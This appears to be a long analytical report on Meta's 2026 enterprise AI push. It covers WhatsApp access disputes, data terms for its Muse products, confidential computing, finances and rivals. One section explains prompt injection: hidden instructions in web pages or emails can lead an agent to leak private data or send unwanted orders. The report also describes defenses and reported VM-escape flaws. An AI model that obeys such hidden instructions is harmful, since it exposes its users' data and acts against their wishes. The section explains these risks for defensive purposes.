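A shop can still choose another company's customer-service agent, but since October it has had to pay Meta to deliver that agent's replies after the first 1,000 service messages each month. The fee is small in Brazil compared with the cost of the AI. However, Meta can change its rates every quarter with a month's notice, and competing suppliers have no control over them.

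Meta could also favor Meta Business Agent by sending more customers to the businesses that use it. In June, the company said it was making these businesses easier to find on WhatsApp, including when people type their names into the search bar. If businesses that use other agents do not get the same treatment, they will have a reason to switch that is unrelated to the quality of the agents' answers.

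### The dispute over rival chatbots

Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to keep general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT off the interface that businesses use to send messages. The change applied to new companies from October 2025 and to existing ones from January 15, 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) explained that customer-support bots could stay. An airline could therefore keep a bot that used an OpenAI model to answer passengers, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT through the interface.

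The rule let Meta AI, Meta's own general-purpose assistant, stay in WhatsApp. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule in Italy while it investigated, and the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own case. The Commission said in February 2026 that Meta appeared to have broken the law. According to the Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), the rule risked keeping competitors out of a fast-growing market or stopping them from expanding in it.

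In its defense, Meta has argued that it built the interface for businesses to serve their customers and that general-purpose chatbots strained its systems. It has also said that people can easily reach these chatbots through app stores, websites and their phones' operating systems.

The argument about strain became weaker in March, when Meta let the assistants back in across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) but charged them for every message. The fee could pay for extra computers, but the arrangement also showed that Meta could handle the traffic. The argument about alternatives is stronger, since anyone with a smartphone can install ChatGPT in a minute. But WhatsApp users already have Meta AI in the app, and many will not bother to install anything else. The case depends heavily on how much that convenience matters.

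The Commission did not accept the fee. It told Meta in April that it intended to order the assistants' return, and Meta stopped charging them in the area on May 13. On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to give them free access until the investigation ends, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026). The European Commission (2026) found that Meta's conduct broke competition rules "at first sight" and could do lasting harm before the case ended. These findings are enough for a temporary order but are not a final ruling against Meta.

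Access now varies by country. The table combines the state of the cases with Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, which Meta last updated on October 15:

| Customer's location | Rival general-purpose assistants | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area, except Italy | Allowed, with no charge since May 13 | The Commission's June order applies until its investigation ends |
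| Italy | Allowed, with no charge since May 13 | The Commission has taken over the Italian case |
| Brazil | Allowed, but Meta charges for each message | Meta says the law requires it to allow them |
| Türkiye | Allowed, with no charge since October 15 | Meta says the law requires it to allow them |
| Elsewhere | Not allowed | Meta's January rule applies |

European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach* (2026) reported that the Commission had absorbed the Italian case into its own. The Commission's investigation appears to be still open as of early December 2026.

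These cases do not stop Meta from selling Meta Business Agent, and companies were always free to use other customer-service bots. But the cases could still affect the agent's business indirectly. If people can ask ChatGPT inside WhatsApp which running shoes to buy, some will have already chosen a pair when they reach the São Paulo shop, and others will go to a shop that ChatGPT recommended instead.

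## Data protection and security for company customers

A company shares different information with Meta through each of the four products. Meta Business Agent reads the messages a shop's customers send, Muse Code can read unreleased software, and the Muse agent can read an employee's entire inbox. With the Muse API, the company's developers decide what to send.

The Muse API has the clearest rules because they are in a contract, Meta's Model API terms of service. On August 5, Meta extended these terms to cover its coding agent, according to the text published by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Customers using the Muse agent and Meta Business Agent rely more on general policies, settings and public promises.

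| Product | What Meta receives | How long Meta keeps it | Training | Ads | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse API, standard tier | Prompts, answers, technical data | "As needed" | No | Apparently not | Model API terms |
| Muse API, contributor tier | The same | "As needed" | Yes | Not clearly excluded | Model API terms, privacy policy |
| Muse Code | Prompts, plus code and files the agent reads | "As needed" under the API terms | Depends on tier or setting | Depends on tier | Model API terms, subscription terms |
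| Muse agent | Everything in the virtual machine, which Meta hosts | No stated period | Yes, unless the user turns it off | No, Meta promises | Settings, launch promises |
| Meta Business Agent | Customers' messages, the shop's own material | No stated period | General policy allows it | General policy allows it | Meta's general policies |

### Retention, training and advertising

API customers own their prompts and the model's answers. On the standard tier, Meta promises not to train its models on this content and acts as a "processor," a term in privacy law for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. That role should also prevent Meta from using the content to target ads. But customers "instruct" Meta to use the content to catch misuse and to improve the safety and security of Meta's products.

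The terms set no deadline for Meta to delete prompts. Meta keeps them as needed to provide the service, comply with the law, review possible abuse and exercise its own rights to use the data. An accounting firm that must delete client records after a fixed period could not tell from the terms whether Meta would delete its copies in time.

Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments*, which covered its earlier API, ruled out training on customers' content. The July terms for the Muse API allowed training only on data from unpaid use. In August, Meta replaced the paid and unpaid categories with standard and discounted ones, so paying for the API no longer guarantees that Meta won't train on a customer's data.

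Training is on by default in the Muse agent, though users can turn it off, according to Fried's *Meta's new motto* (2026). Meta has promised that its advertising system will not receive people's interactions with the agent, as IT168's *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse* (2026) reported. Facebook's policy, however, lets Meta use interactions with its AI to personalize ads, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. An employee who asks Meta AI in Facebook about office chairs may therefore see ads for them, while asking the Muse agent the same question should not affect the ads they see.

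Data protections are least clear for Meta Business Agent. Meta lists "people's interactions with AI at Meta features" among its sources of training data, but the page with that list covers its AI products in general. ConductAtlas noted that, as of July, Meta's privacy policy gave no retention period for AI interactions. The São Paulo shoe shop should find out how these policies apply to its customers' names, addresses and orders before it lets the agent collect them.

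### The contributor tier and zero data retention

On the contributor tier, which costs over 90% less than the standard one, Meta may use prompts and answers to train models and improve its products and services. It takes steps to separate the content from the customer's account before training, but it can review content for quality and safety without separating it. Customers acknowledge that a model trained on their content may produce similar or identical content for others.

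Meta therefore forbids contributor customers from submitting personal, sensitive or confidential information, including code they must keep secret. Compliance is hard to guarantee with a coding agent. Vercel, which hosts websites and provides access to AI models, warns that an agent can read command output and neighboring folders, so Meta may receive more than the developer knowingly sends. For example, a developer might ask for help with a public web page, and the agent might read a file of real customer addresses in the next folder.

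Customers also cannot exempt individual requests from training. A company that is allowed to share only some users' data has to sort the requests itself and send the protected ones through the standard tier.

With zero data retention, the provider answers a request without storing the prompt or the reply. Meta began offering this option to enterprise customers in August. The standard tier rules out training but still lets Meta keep prompts. Zero retention removes most of the risk that a thief could steal stored prompts or a court could order Meta to hand them over, which might still worry a law firm that is satisfied with the promise about training.

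Zero retention covers different things in different contracts. At OpenAI, it keeps customer content out of the logs used to monitor abuse and overrides a developer's request to store a response. Anthropic has made an exception for its most powerful models since June 9, 2026. A company negotiating with Meta should therefore ask whether zero retention covers Muse Wonder and whether Meta still keeps requests that its safety systems flag.

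Buying through a cloud provider may be simpler. On October 2, Meta added terms for customers who use its models on an authorized outside platform. Meta says it does not receive or train on their prompts and answers, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services*. It may still receive the customer's name, location, usage and billing figures. The customer would have to check the cloud provider's retention rules instead of Meta's, but may already have done that for other software.

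### Muse Confidential VM

Each Muse agent works in a virtual machine that separates one user's data from another's. But Meta runs the underlying server, and whoever controls a server can normally read the memory of the virtual machines on it. Meta plans to solve this with Muse Confidential VM. Deutscher reported in September that it would arrive later in 2026 and isolate the agent so well that even Meta could not read its contents. As of early December, Meta does not appear to have released it.

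In systems of this kind, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key the server's operator cannot obtain, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Zhang's Google tutorial, *vTPM Remote Attestation on Confidential Virtual Machine*, explains that this protects data while a program is using it. Disk encryption does not, because a program has to decrypt a file before working on it.

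Encrypted memory would be little use if Meta could put a program inside the virtual machine that copied the data out. Remote attestation guards against this by proving what software is running:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
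3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.
4. If both checks succeed, the device releases the key that unlocks the user's data.

Meta's version may differ in its details, but in any such system, a matching fingerprint proves only which software is running. Someone still has to examine that software to find out whether it leaks data. Meta plans to share a "continuous audit" so that users can verify the technology. Meta will probably update the agent often, so a single inspection at launch would soon be out of date. Ideally, outside experts would inspect every version, and a customer could check that its virtual machine was running an inspected version.

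Customers would also still have to trust the chipmaker. The AI company Cohere sells a system based on the same idea, and Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere and the cloud provider among the parties customers do not need to trust. But it acknowledges that some of the hardware maker's low-level software is closed, so customers can confirm that the software is genuine but cannot inspect it.

Data that leaves the virtual machine is a bigger problem. Sheasha says the Muse agent sends out limited data for inference and telemetry (technical measurements of how the system is working). If the agent sends a contract to a model on an ordinary server, Meta could in principle read it there, so that server would need the same protection. Protection inside the virtual machine also can't prevent the bicycle shop's supplier from reading the emails the agent sends it, or the payment service from knowing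 what the shop spent.

Confidential VM could make it harder for an employer to control its files. If an employee left with company files in a personal agent, Meta could not open the virtual machine to recover or delete particular files. A company edition would need some way to give the employer access without giving Meta access.

### Instructions hidden in email and web pages

Encryption does not stop an agent from disclosing data it can read. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it should only read. It may therefore follow instructions that someone has hidden in the page, which is called prompt injection. A forged email can fool an employee similarly, but an agent reads far more and can act within seconds.

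Meta has warned that prompt injection can lead an agent to leak private data or take actions its user did not want. Under its guideline for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these abilities at once: reading untrusted text, accessing private data, and changing or sending things. The Muse agent needs all three to reorder inner tubes, because it reads the supplier's website, uses the shop's invoices and places an order, so a person should supervise it under Meta's rule.

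Sheasha describes a design that assumes attackers will sometimes fool the agent. Meta trained the model to be alert to prompt injection, and separate models and filters inspect its inputs and outputs. The agent runs in one part of its virtual machine, while passwords and security programs are in another, so an attacker who took full control of the agent's part would not fully control the machine. The agent also cannot override Sentinel, the program that checks its outgoing actions. If hidden text caused the agent to try to email the shop's price list to a stranger, Sentinel could block the message or ask the owner.

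Meta tested the agent by having its employees use it, simulating attacks and paying outside researchers to find flaws through a private program. It opened the program to everyone at launch, with rewards of up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. Rewards of that size give skilled people a reason to find and report flaws, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed. A company would want to know both that rate and the share of legitimate tasks that the defenses block by mistake.

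Meta's researchers have also released LlamaFirewall, an open-source defense for AI agents. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, its components block attacks, detect when someone has hijacked an agent's goal, and find insecure code. Results for LlamaFirewall would be a poor guide to how well the Muse agent resists attack, since the agent has a different model and its own defenses.

### Security flaws in the Muse agent

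Shortly before the September launch, Meta's engineers found flaws that could have let someone break out of the agent's virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal Meta databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). Word of the problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it. Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the work began on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends."

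An anonymous Meta source told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay, and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account, though the internal post supports the claim about the rush. Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch is not necessarily unusual. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make the agent "safe, secure and private."

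More flaws came to light after the launch:

- **September 22:** Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, reported a flaw for which Meta had not yet issued a fix. Columbus later reported that Meta had patched the agent's zero-day, the term for a flaw that becomes known before a fix is available.
- **September 25:** The Information reported another flaw, which could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. An outside researcher had found it through Meta's reward program. Meta first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels, and was adding a clearer safety warning to the agent, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026).
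- **November 24:** Researchers had found a chain of flaws that could expose a user's private chats through a single malicious web page, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*.

These reports describe what attackers could have done, and none describes a confirmed theft of customer data. New software often has serious flaws, and it is better for Meta to pay researchers to find them before criminals do. But a company with several hundred employees using the agent has far more to lose from one flaw than a single user does. The number of flaws found in less than three months is a good reason to keep the agent away from confidential accounts for now.

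Confidential VM might limit the damage from some of them. If an attacker escaped from one virtual machine, encrypted memory could make it harder to read the others on the same server. It would not protect Meta's internal databases, and it would do little against a web page that misleads the agent running inside the virtual machine.

### Certifications and data location

Large companies commonly ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the supplier's security controls, or a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Amplifying found neither listed for Muse Code. Buyers should ask for evidence on each product separately, because a data center's certificate may not cover an agent that runs there.

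Some companies must also keep their data in a particular country or region. European customers of the Muse API contract with Meta Platforms Ireland, but this does not determine where Meta processes their prompts. If Meta will not commit to a location in writing, a company could look for a cloud provider that offers a Muse model in the region it needs.

### Meta's privacy record

The Muse agent's design partly supports CJ Desai's claim that Meta built security and privacy into its enterprise products "from the outset". Social Media Today reported that Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messaging app Signal and helped design WhatsApp's encryption, contributed to the way the agent separates users' data. But engineers were still strengthening that separation when the agent launched. The default settings also fit the claim poorly, since both the Muse agent and Muse Code subscriptions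 let Meta train on a user's data until the user objects.

Meta's history makes the claim harder to accept on trust. According to IT168, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, brought a case against Facebook in 2011 for making private information public without users' consent, and the company settled. In 2019, the FTC fined it a record $5 billion for further privacy violations. That year it also emerged that Facebook had stored millions of passwords without encryption. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an outside firm obtained data on millions of users without authorization.

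In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 29 American states over harm to social media users. It also faces a $942 million judgment in New Mexico over harm to children. These cases matter for Meta's reputation, but a corporate buyer can learn more about how Meta has handled data from the older privacy cases.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called the Muse agent safe, secure and private, according to The National, and Zuckerberg said users choose which services it can access and can disconnect them at any time. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that people should have a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see their information.

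Meta's incentives have also changed somewhat, since it expects subscriptions and commissions, rather than targeted ads, to pay for the Muse agent. Fried still sees a trust gap that Meta can close only by building a new track record. Turning training off by default would be an easy first step, since Meta already offers the setting.

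## Why Meta wants revenue from companies

Meta's advertising business is very profitable, but in the third quarter of 2026 the company spent more cash than it took in because it is building AI data centers so quickly. Selling AI to other companies is one way to earn some of that money back. Mark Zuckerberg argued for this on the October 21 earnings call, starting with the point that serving another customer costs little once a model is ready.

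### Meta's finances in the third quarter

Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue. Other revenue from its apps was growing fast but was only $1.1 billion. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which accounts for nearly all of its 26% growth in revenue. Estrada attributes the higher prices partly to a favorable economy, so a recession could hurt almost all of Meta's revenue.

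The table compares the quarter with the same quarter in 2025. Revenue, costs and operating income come from Meta's results, and Gerut reported the other two figures.

| Billions of dollars | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 64.6 |
| Costs and expenses | 30.7 | 51.6 |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 13.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | −2.1 |

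Operating income fell because of a $9.9 billion charge for Meta's August settlement with American states. Without the charge, it would have risen 11% to $22.9 billion, but that is still much slower than revenue grew.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. The settlement probably explains little of the fall, since Meta will pay the states over about ten years. Judging by the figures, operations brought in about $32.8 billion, up from $30 billion a year earlier, while capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion. Free cash flow was still positive in the second quarter, at $784 million (Meta, 2026). According to *Meta迎来“分裂季”*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, the third quarter was the first with negative free cash flow since Meta went public in 2012.

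Free cash flow will probably be worse in the fourth quarter. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, and has raised the bottom of that range from $130 billion. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months. It forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. Even if every dollar above the third quarter's revenue became cash, free cash flow would be between minus $5 billion and minus $18 billion.

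Meta can afford this spending for a while. It ended September with $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion in debt. It is cutting back on virtual reality and expects the annual loss at Reality Labs to shrink to about $15 billion next year. It is also creating a class of nonvoting shares, which it could sell without weakening Zuckerberg's control, although it has no specific plan to raise money that way.

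Corporate customers would make it easier for Meta to keep up its spending in a bad year for advertising, though it does not need them to survive. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts she hoped the enterprise business would become "a new diversified recurring revenue stream," Estrada reported. Recurring revenue is money customers pay regularly, as with a subscription.

### The fixed-cost argument

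Training a model is a fixed cost, because Meta pays the same amount whether ten companies use the model or ten million. The marginal cost is the cost of handling one more request, mostly electricity and server time. The margin is the share of the price left after the marginal cost.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 60 cents per million tokens to run (both numbers are invented). Customers pay $1.68 per million tokens, the average price of Muse Spark 1.3 for the retailer that drafts replies to customer emails. Each million tokens leaves $1.08 after running costs, a margin of 64%.

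| Tokens sold | Revenue | Running cost | Training cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 trillion | $0.84 billion | $0.30 billion | $1 billion | −$0.46 billion |
| 1,000 trillion | $1.68 billion | $0.60 billion | $1 billion | $0.08 billion |
| 2,000 trillion | $3.36 billion | $1.20 billion | $1 billion | $1.16 billion |

The company breaks even at about 926 trillion tokens. When sales double from 1,000 trillion to 2,000 trillion, profit grows more than fourteenfold, because the training cost stays the same.

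Meta's position is better than the table suggests because it would train the models for its own apps anyway. It has already committed to the $1 billion, so selling 500 trillion tokens, which looks like a loss in the table, would still leave it $540 million better off than selling none. This is the strength of Zuckerberg's argument and explains why he wants as much high-margin inference as Meta can get.

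He also said that Meta can use the same computing capacity for many purposes. If few companies buy the Muse API, Meta can use the servers to run the Muse agent or improve its ads instead. A business that only sells models has fewer other uses for its servers when sales are weak.

### When the argument holds

The argument works only if companies want the model, Meta has machines to spare, and the price is higher than the running cost.

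Meta probably meets the condition about the model for now. Its models are close to the best, but customers can leave easily because the API uses competitors' request formats, so Meta has to keep paying the fixed cost of training new models. Muse Spark 1.3 had been on sale for only about two months when the much cheaper Muse Ember nearly matched it. Zuckerberg said in October that a model larger than Muse Wonder was already in development. Meta has to earn back each model's training cost before a newer one replaces it.

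Whether Meta has spare capacity is more doubtful. Li said that Meta's costs had risen partly because it was buying more from outside cloud companies and paying for "third-party AI tokens," meaning the use of other companies' models. Meta is therefore buying the same kind of service it wants to sell. In the example, if Meta had to rent servers at $1.90 per million tokens to handle an extra customer, it would lose 22 cents on each million tokens. Some of its own machines may still be idle at certain hours, but Meta does not appear to have published how many.

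On the July earnings call, Zuckerberg had already said he saw major potential in selling businesses AI tools, APIs and computing power, Kanchwala reported in *Meta Earnings*. But according to the headline of *Meta电话会* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 网易, he also said on the call that selling off computing power for short-term profit would be foolish. The remarks are compatible if he meant that Meta should keep control of its capacity and sell only what it cannot put to better use. That may be why the enterprise unit started with models and agents instead of renting out bare servers.

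Meta does not appear to have published what Spark costs to run, but the contributor tier offers a clue. On that tier, the retailer would pay roughly a fifteenth of the standard price for the same model. Either Spark is very cheap to run, which would give the standard tier an excellent margin and be very good news for the enterprise unit, or Meta accepts a loss on the contributor tier to get training data. The price list alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

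### What $10 billion a year would take

A new business would need to bring in something like $10 billion a year to matter at Meta's size. That is about 4% of Meta's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. At $1.68 per million tokens, Meta would have to sell about 6,000 trillion tokens a year, or 16 trillion a day.

The number depends heavily on which model customers choose:

| Model | Average price per million tokens | Tokens a day for $10 billion a year | Customers the size of the retailer |
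|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $0.16 | About 170 trillion | 5 million |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.68 | 16 trillion | 466,000 |
| Muse Wonder | $6.29 | 4.4 trillion | 125,000 |

A few software companies with millions of users could buy as much from Meta as many thousands of retailers would. Winning some of these software companies would matter far more than the total number of accounts.

Meta Business Agent handled 10 million conversations a week in June. If each conversation had used as many tokens as the shoe shop's, the agent would have used about 130 billion tokens a day, less than 1% of the 16 trillion. At the platform's present rate, that usage would bring in around $94 million a year.

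Meta could also reach $10 billion a year through subscriptions if about 42 million people paid $20 a month. Its existing sales of WhatsApp messages and subscriptions might reach that figure sooner. Growth of 59% a year seldom lasts, but two more years of it would take those sales from their current annual rate of $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion.

Ten billion dollars of sales would also equal only about 7% of Meta's expected capital expenditure for 2026. Meta will use the equipment for years, though, so it is a little fairer to compare sales with the yearly cost. If the equipment lasts five years on average, the 2026 spending costs about $28 billion a year. At the example's 64% margin, $10 billion of sales would leave $6.4 billion, almost a quarter of that yearly cost. That would help, but advertising and the Muse agent would still have to justify most of the spending.

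### Competition for Meta's computers

The Muse agent needs the same machines. 钛媒体 reported in October that Meta had not launched it worldwide mainly because of a shortage of computing power. If so, any server Meta gives to outside customers is one it can't use to bring Muse to more countries.

Free use of the agent could consume 16 trillion tokens a day, as many as Meta would have to sell in the Spark example. It would reach that level if the 10 million people who had set up the agent by October each used 11% of their weekly allowance of 100 million free tokens. Actual use is probably much lower, since only about a quarter of them use the agent on a given day.

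Zuckerberg replies that Meta expects a tenfold gain in efficiency within a year. The company plans to use smaller models, make better use of its graphics chips, speed up inference, and move work to off-peak hours. 钛媒体 considers the target extremely aggressive for a single year. However, the gains from these methods multiply. For example, halving the computing each task needs and doubling the work each chip does would together give a fourfold gain.

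But a more efficient agent may not leave more computing capacity for companies. Meta is building capacity for the agent to serve over 1 billion users, a hundred times as many as it had in October. If each of them used the agent as much as people do now, Meta would need ten times as much computing for it as today, even after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Off-peak hours are more promising. Offices use most of their AI during the working day, while many people shop in the evening, so the same servers could handle some of both. A discount for overnight batch work would help Meta use spare capacity, but the Muse API did not appear to have one in November.

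Advertising may compete more strongly than the agent for Meta's computing capacity. Zuckerberg said Meta had not yet found the limit of what more computing could do for its main business, and was testing whether Muse Wonder could improve its recommendation and advertising systems on its own. A 4% rise in advertising revenue would be worth about $10 billion a year, and Meta could get it from its existing advertisers. An hour of server time might therefore earn more if it were used to choose ads than to answer a bank's API requests. Selling to companies makes most sense once additional computing starts to bring smaller gains in advertising.

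### Falling prices and the cost of selling

Token prices have been falling quickly. If a customer like the retailer moves from Spark 1.3 to Ember, it has to use more than ten times as many tokens for Meta to earn the same revenue.

Lower running costs offset only part of this. Suppose the price and the running cost in the earlier example both fell by 90%. The margin would still be 64%, but Meta would make 10.8 cents on each million tokens instead of $1.08. Training would still cost $1 billion, so to break even Meta would have to sell about 9.3 quadrillion tokens instead of 926 trillion.

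Demand could grow that much as companies move from chatbots to agents, and cheaper tokens make it worthwhile to automate work that was too expensive to automate before. Companies also pay much more for the strongest models, as Wonder's price shows. But Zuckerberg said Meta would soon release a lighter model about as capable as Wonder. It would cost Meta less to run but would also give customers a reason to stop paying Wonder's price.

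Large companies also expect a supplier's staff to negotiate contracts, answer security questions and help with installation. Suppose a salesperson with technical support costs Meta $400,000 a year. At a 64% margin, that person would have to bring in about $625,000 in sales, or 29 customers like the retailer, to cover the cost. According to Veiga, Meta had 66,775 employees on September 30, 15% fewer than a year earlier, so it would be hiring for a new business soon after large layoffs.

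This expense is easier to control than the others. Developers can sign up for the API without speaking to anyone, and cloud companies that resell Muse models already have sales staff. Estrada quotes Li as saying Meta would increase its investment in line with "demonstrated customer demand and product market fit." That is a sensible way to limit losses, but it may be slow because some large companies will not buy until the supplier has the staff and controls they need.

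### Meta's timetable

Meta has not promised much revenue soon. The unit is concentrating on charging developers for models and Muse Code, according to *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. It plans to turn next to small and medium-sized businesses, then offer larger companies a version of the Muse agent that they can build into their own systems.

This order fits the fixed-cost argument, since developers are the cheapest customers to reach and the API is ready. It also means the product with the fewest obvious substitutes, an agent connected to Meta's network of shoppers and shops, will reach large companies last.

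Li expects the opportunity to "develop over multiple years." AI revenue could start in 2027, according to 东方财富网's summary of the call. This is the closest thing to guidance for that year, but it includes no dollar figure and covers more than the enterprise unit. Meta's formal revenue forecast extends only to the end of 2026.

Li was more confident about the market. She told analysts that "traditional enterprise companies" did not have it "locked down," and pointed out that some of the market's leaders did not exist a few years ago. They succeeded by investing heavily in models, she said, and Meta has done the same. The comparison is fair on models, but those companies chose business customers early, while Meta built its products and sales force around advertising and consumers.

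### How investors reacted

Investors were enthusiastic about the Muse agent before they knew how much it would cost. In September, Meta's shares had their best month since 2022, which 财联社 attributes to the agent's early success. The enterprise unit can't have contributed much to the rise, since Meta announced it only two days before the month ended.

Meta's shares rose after its October results but fell the next day. Gerut reported a gain of more than 5% when the figures came out, and Veiga put it at 2.9% later that evening. The next morning, the shares were down about 3% before the market opened. Reuters' *Meta falls as investors balance Muse growth with rising AI costs* (2026) described investors as weighing the agent's growth against the cost of Meta's AI expansion. The shares closed about 7% lower, which took more than $100 billion off the company's value and wiped out its gain for the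 year.

Besides the AI spending, investors had bad news from New Mexico, where a judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair. Meta plans to appeal. El Español's *Meta se desploma un 7% en bolsa tras presentar resultados* (2026) linked the fall in the shares to both the penalty and the results. News of the penalty came out hours before the results, yet the shares rose that evening, when investors could already have known about it. This suggests that the penalty does not fully explain the fall, but one day's trading is not enough to separate its effect from that of the results.

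Analysts disagree about the spending. 钛媒体 reports that UBS and Deutsche Bank regard the company's computing capacity as an asset that produces revenue, because AI has already made Meta's ads more effective. Goldman Sachs also recommends the shares, but warns that it is still unclear how much Meta will earn from outside customers and how soon it will recover its investment. Melissa Otto, who heads research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, wrote before the results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

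Goldman's doubt is the most relevant to the enterprise unit, because better ads are weak evidence that companies will buy Meta's models. None of the three banks forecasts revenue for CJ Desai's unit in the views 钛媒体 reports. Meta has given them little basis for a forecast, because it has not published the unit's sales or the margin it earns per token.

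## How Meta compares with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Meta's main rivals for corporate AI spending all had a head start. OpenAI and Anthropic earn billions of dollars a quarter from companies, and Microsoft and Google already supply many of the same companies with email, document software and cloud computing. Meta deals with companies mostly through advertising and WhatsApp, so its chances depend a good deal on which department is buying.

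### How a large company buys AI

Suppose an airline with 5,000 employees wants a model to help its staff settle lost-baggage claims. A small team would typically start with a trial, running a few hundred old claims through two or three models and comparing the results with what staff decided. The trial is cheap, and any supplier with an API can take part.

The security review is slower. The airline's security staff ask where the supplier processes passengers' data, how long it keeps the data and who can read it, and want evidence such as an auditor's report. Lawyers then negotiate the price, the liability for mistakes and the notice the supplier must give before withdrawing a model. The review and negotiation can take months with an unfamiliar supplier.

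Next, the airline's engineers connect the model to the booking and baggage systems and make sure employees can't use it to see records they couldn't otherwise open. The airline might start with one airport, train the staff there and expand if the results are good. After that, the airline needs someone to call when the system fails on a holiday weekend.

AI companies increasingly send their own engineers to work in customers' offices during these later stages. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* traces the practice to the data-analysis company Palantir. OpenAI has set up a majority-owned subsidiary for it with more than $4 billion in initial investment, Anthropic has formed a venture with Wall Street firms, and Google Cloud is building its own team. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, these engineers write custom code and help customers get past internal disagreements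 about AI.

An existing cloud account can shorten the process, because the airline has already reviewed that supplier and can pay for the model on the same bill. Anthropic gets nearly half of its revenue through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an article on the company's filing to go public.

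### Where each supplier starts

| Supplier | What a company may already have | Main AI products for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Office, Azure cloud account | Copilot assistant and agents, models on Azure |
| Google | Workspace, Google Cloud account | Gemini models, agents for Workspace |
| OpenAI | Staff who use ChatGPT | ChatGPT Work, Codex, Dots (a platform for agents), API |
| Anthropic | An account with a cloud that sells Claude | Claude, Claude Code, API |
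| Meta | Advertising account, WhatsApp number, Facebook page | Muse agent, Meta Business Agent, Muse API, Muse Code |

Microsoft would probably find it easiest to sell to the airline. If the staff already write to passengers in Outlook and keep their procedures in Word, Copilot can work with those emails and documents where they are, and the administrators who manage the accounts already know Microsoft. Google has the same advantage at companies that use Gmail and Google Docs.

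OpenAI and Anthropic have no office suite of that size, so they sell directly and through cloud providers and consultants. Anthropic's partners include the consulting firm Deloitte, which has made Claude available to more than 470,000 of its employees, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The profile lists Anthropic's self-service plan for larger organizations at $20 per user per month, plus tokens at API prices. For the airline's 5,000 employees, that would be $1.2 million a year before token charges.

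OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that a contract with Microsoft's Azure had held back OpenAI's sales through other clouds. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Friar learned from Anthropic's success how much those sales were worth, and that she expects them to help OpenAI considerably in 2027.

Meta has some of these channels too. Google Cloud, Oracle Cloud and Netlify sell its models, and SiliconANGLE reported in August that developers could also get Muse Spark through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. An airline with a Google Cloud account could therefore try Muse without signing a contract with Meta. But Google has its own model, Gemini, to sell, so its salespeople have no obvious reason to recommend Muse.

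### Revenue and customers in fall 2026

The best recent figures are for OpenAI and Anthropic, for the three months ending September 30:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Share from companies | About half | About 80%, a mid-2026 estimate |
| Implied revenue from companies | About $5 billion | About $13.6 billion |

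Anthropic's revenue figure comes from its amended filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The 80% share is from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which predates the filing. OpenAI is still private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the revenue figure to an unnamed person, and Friar gave the same figure.

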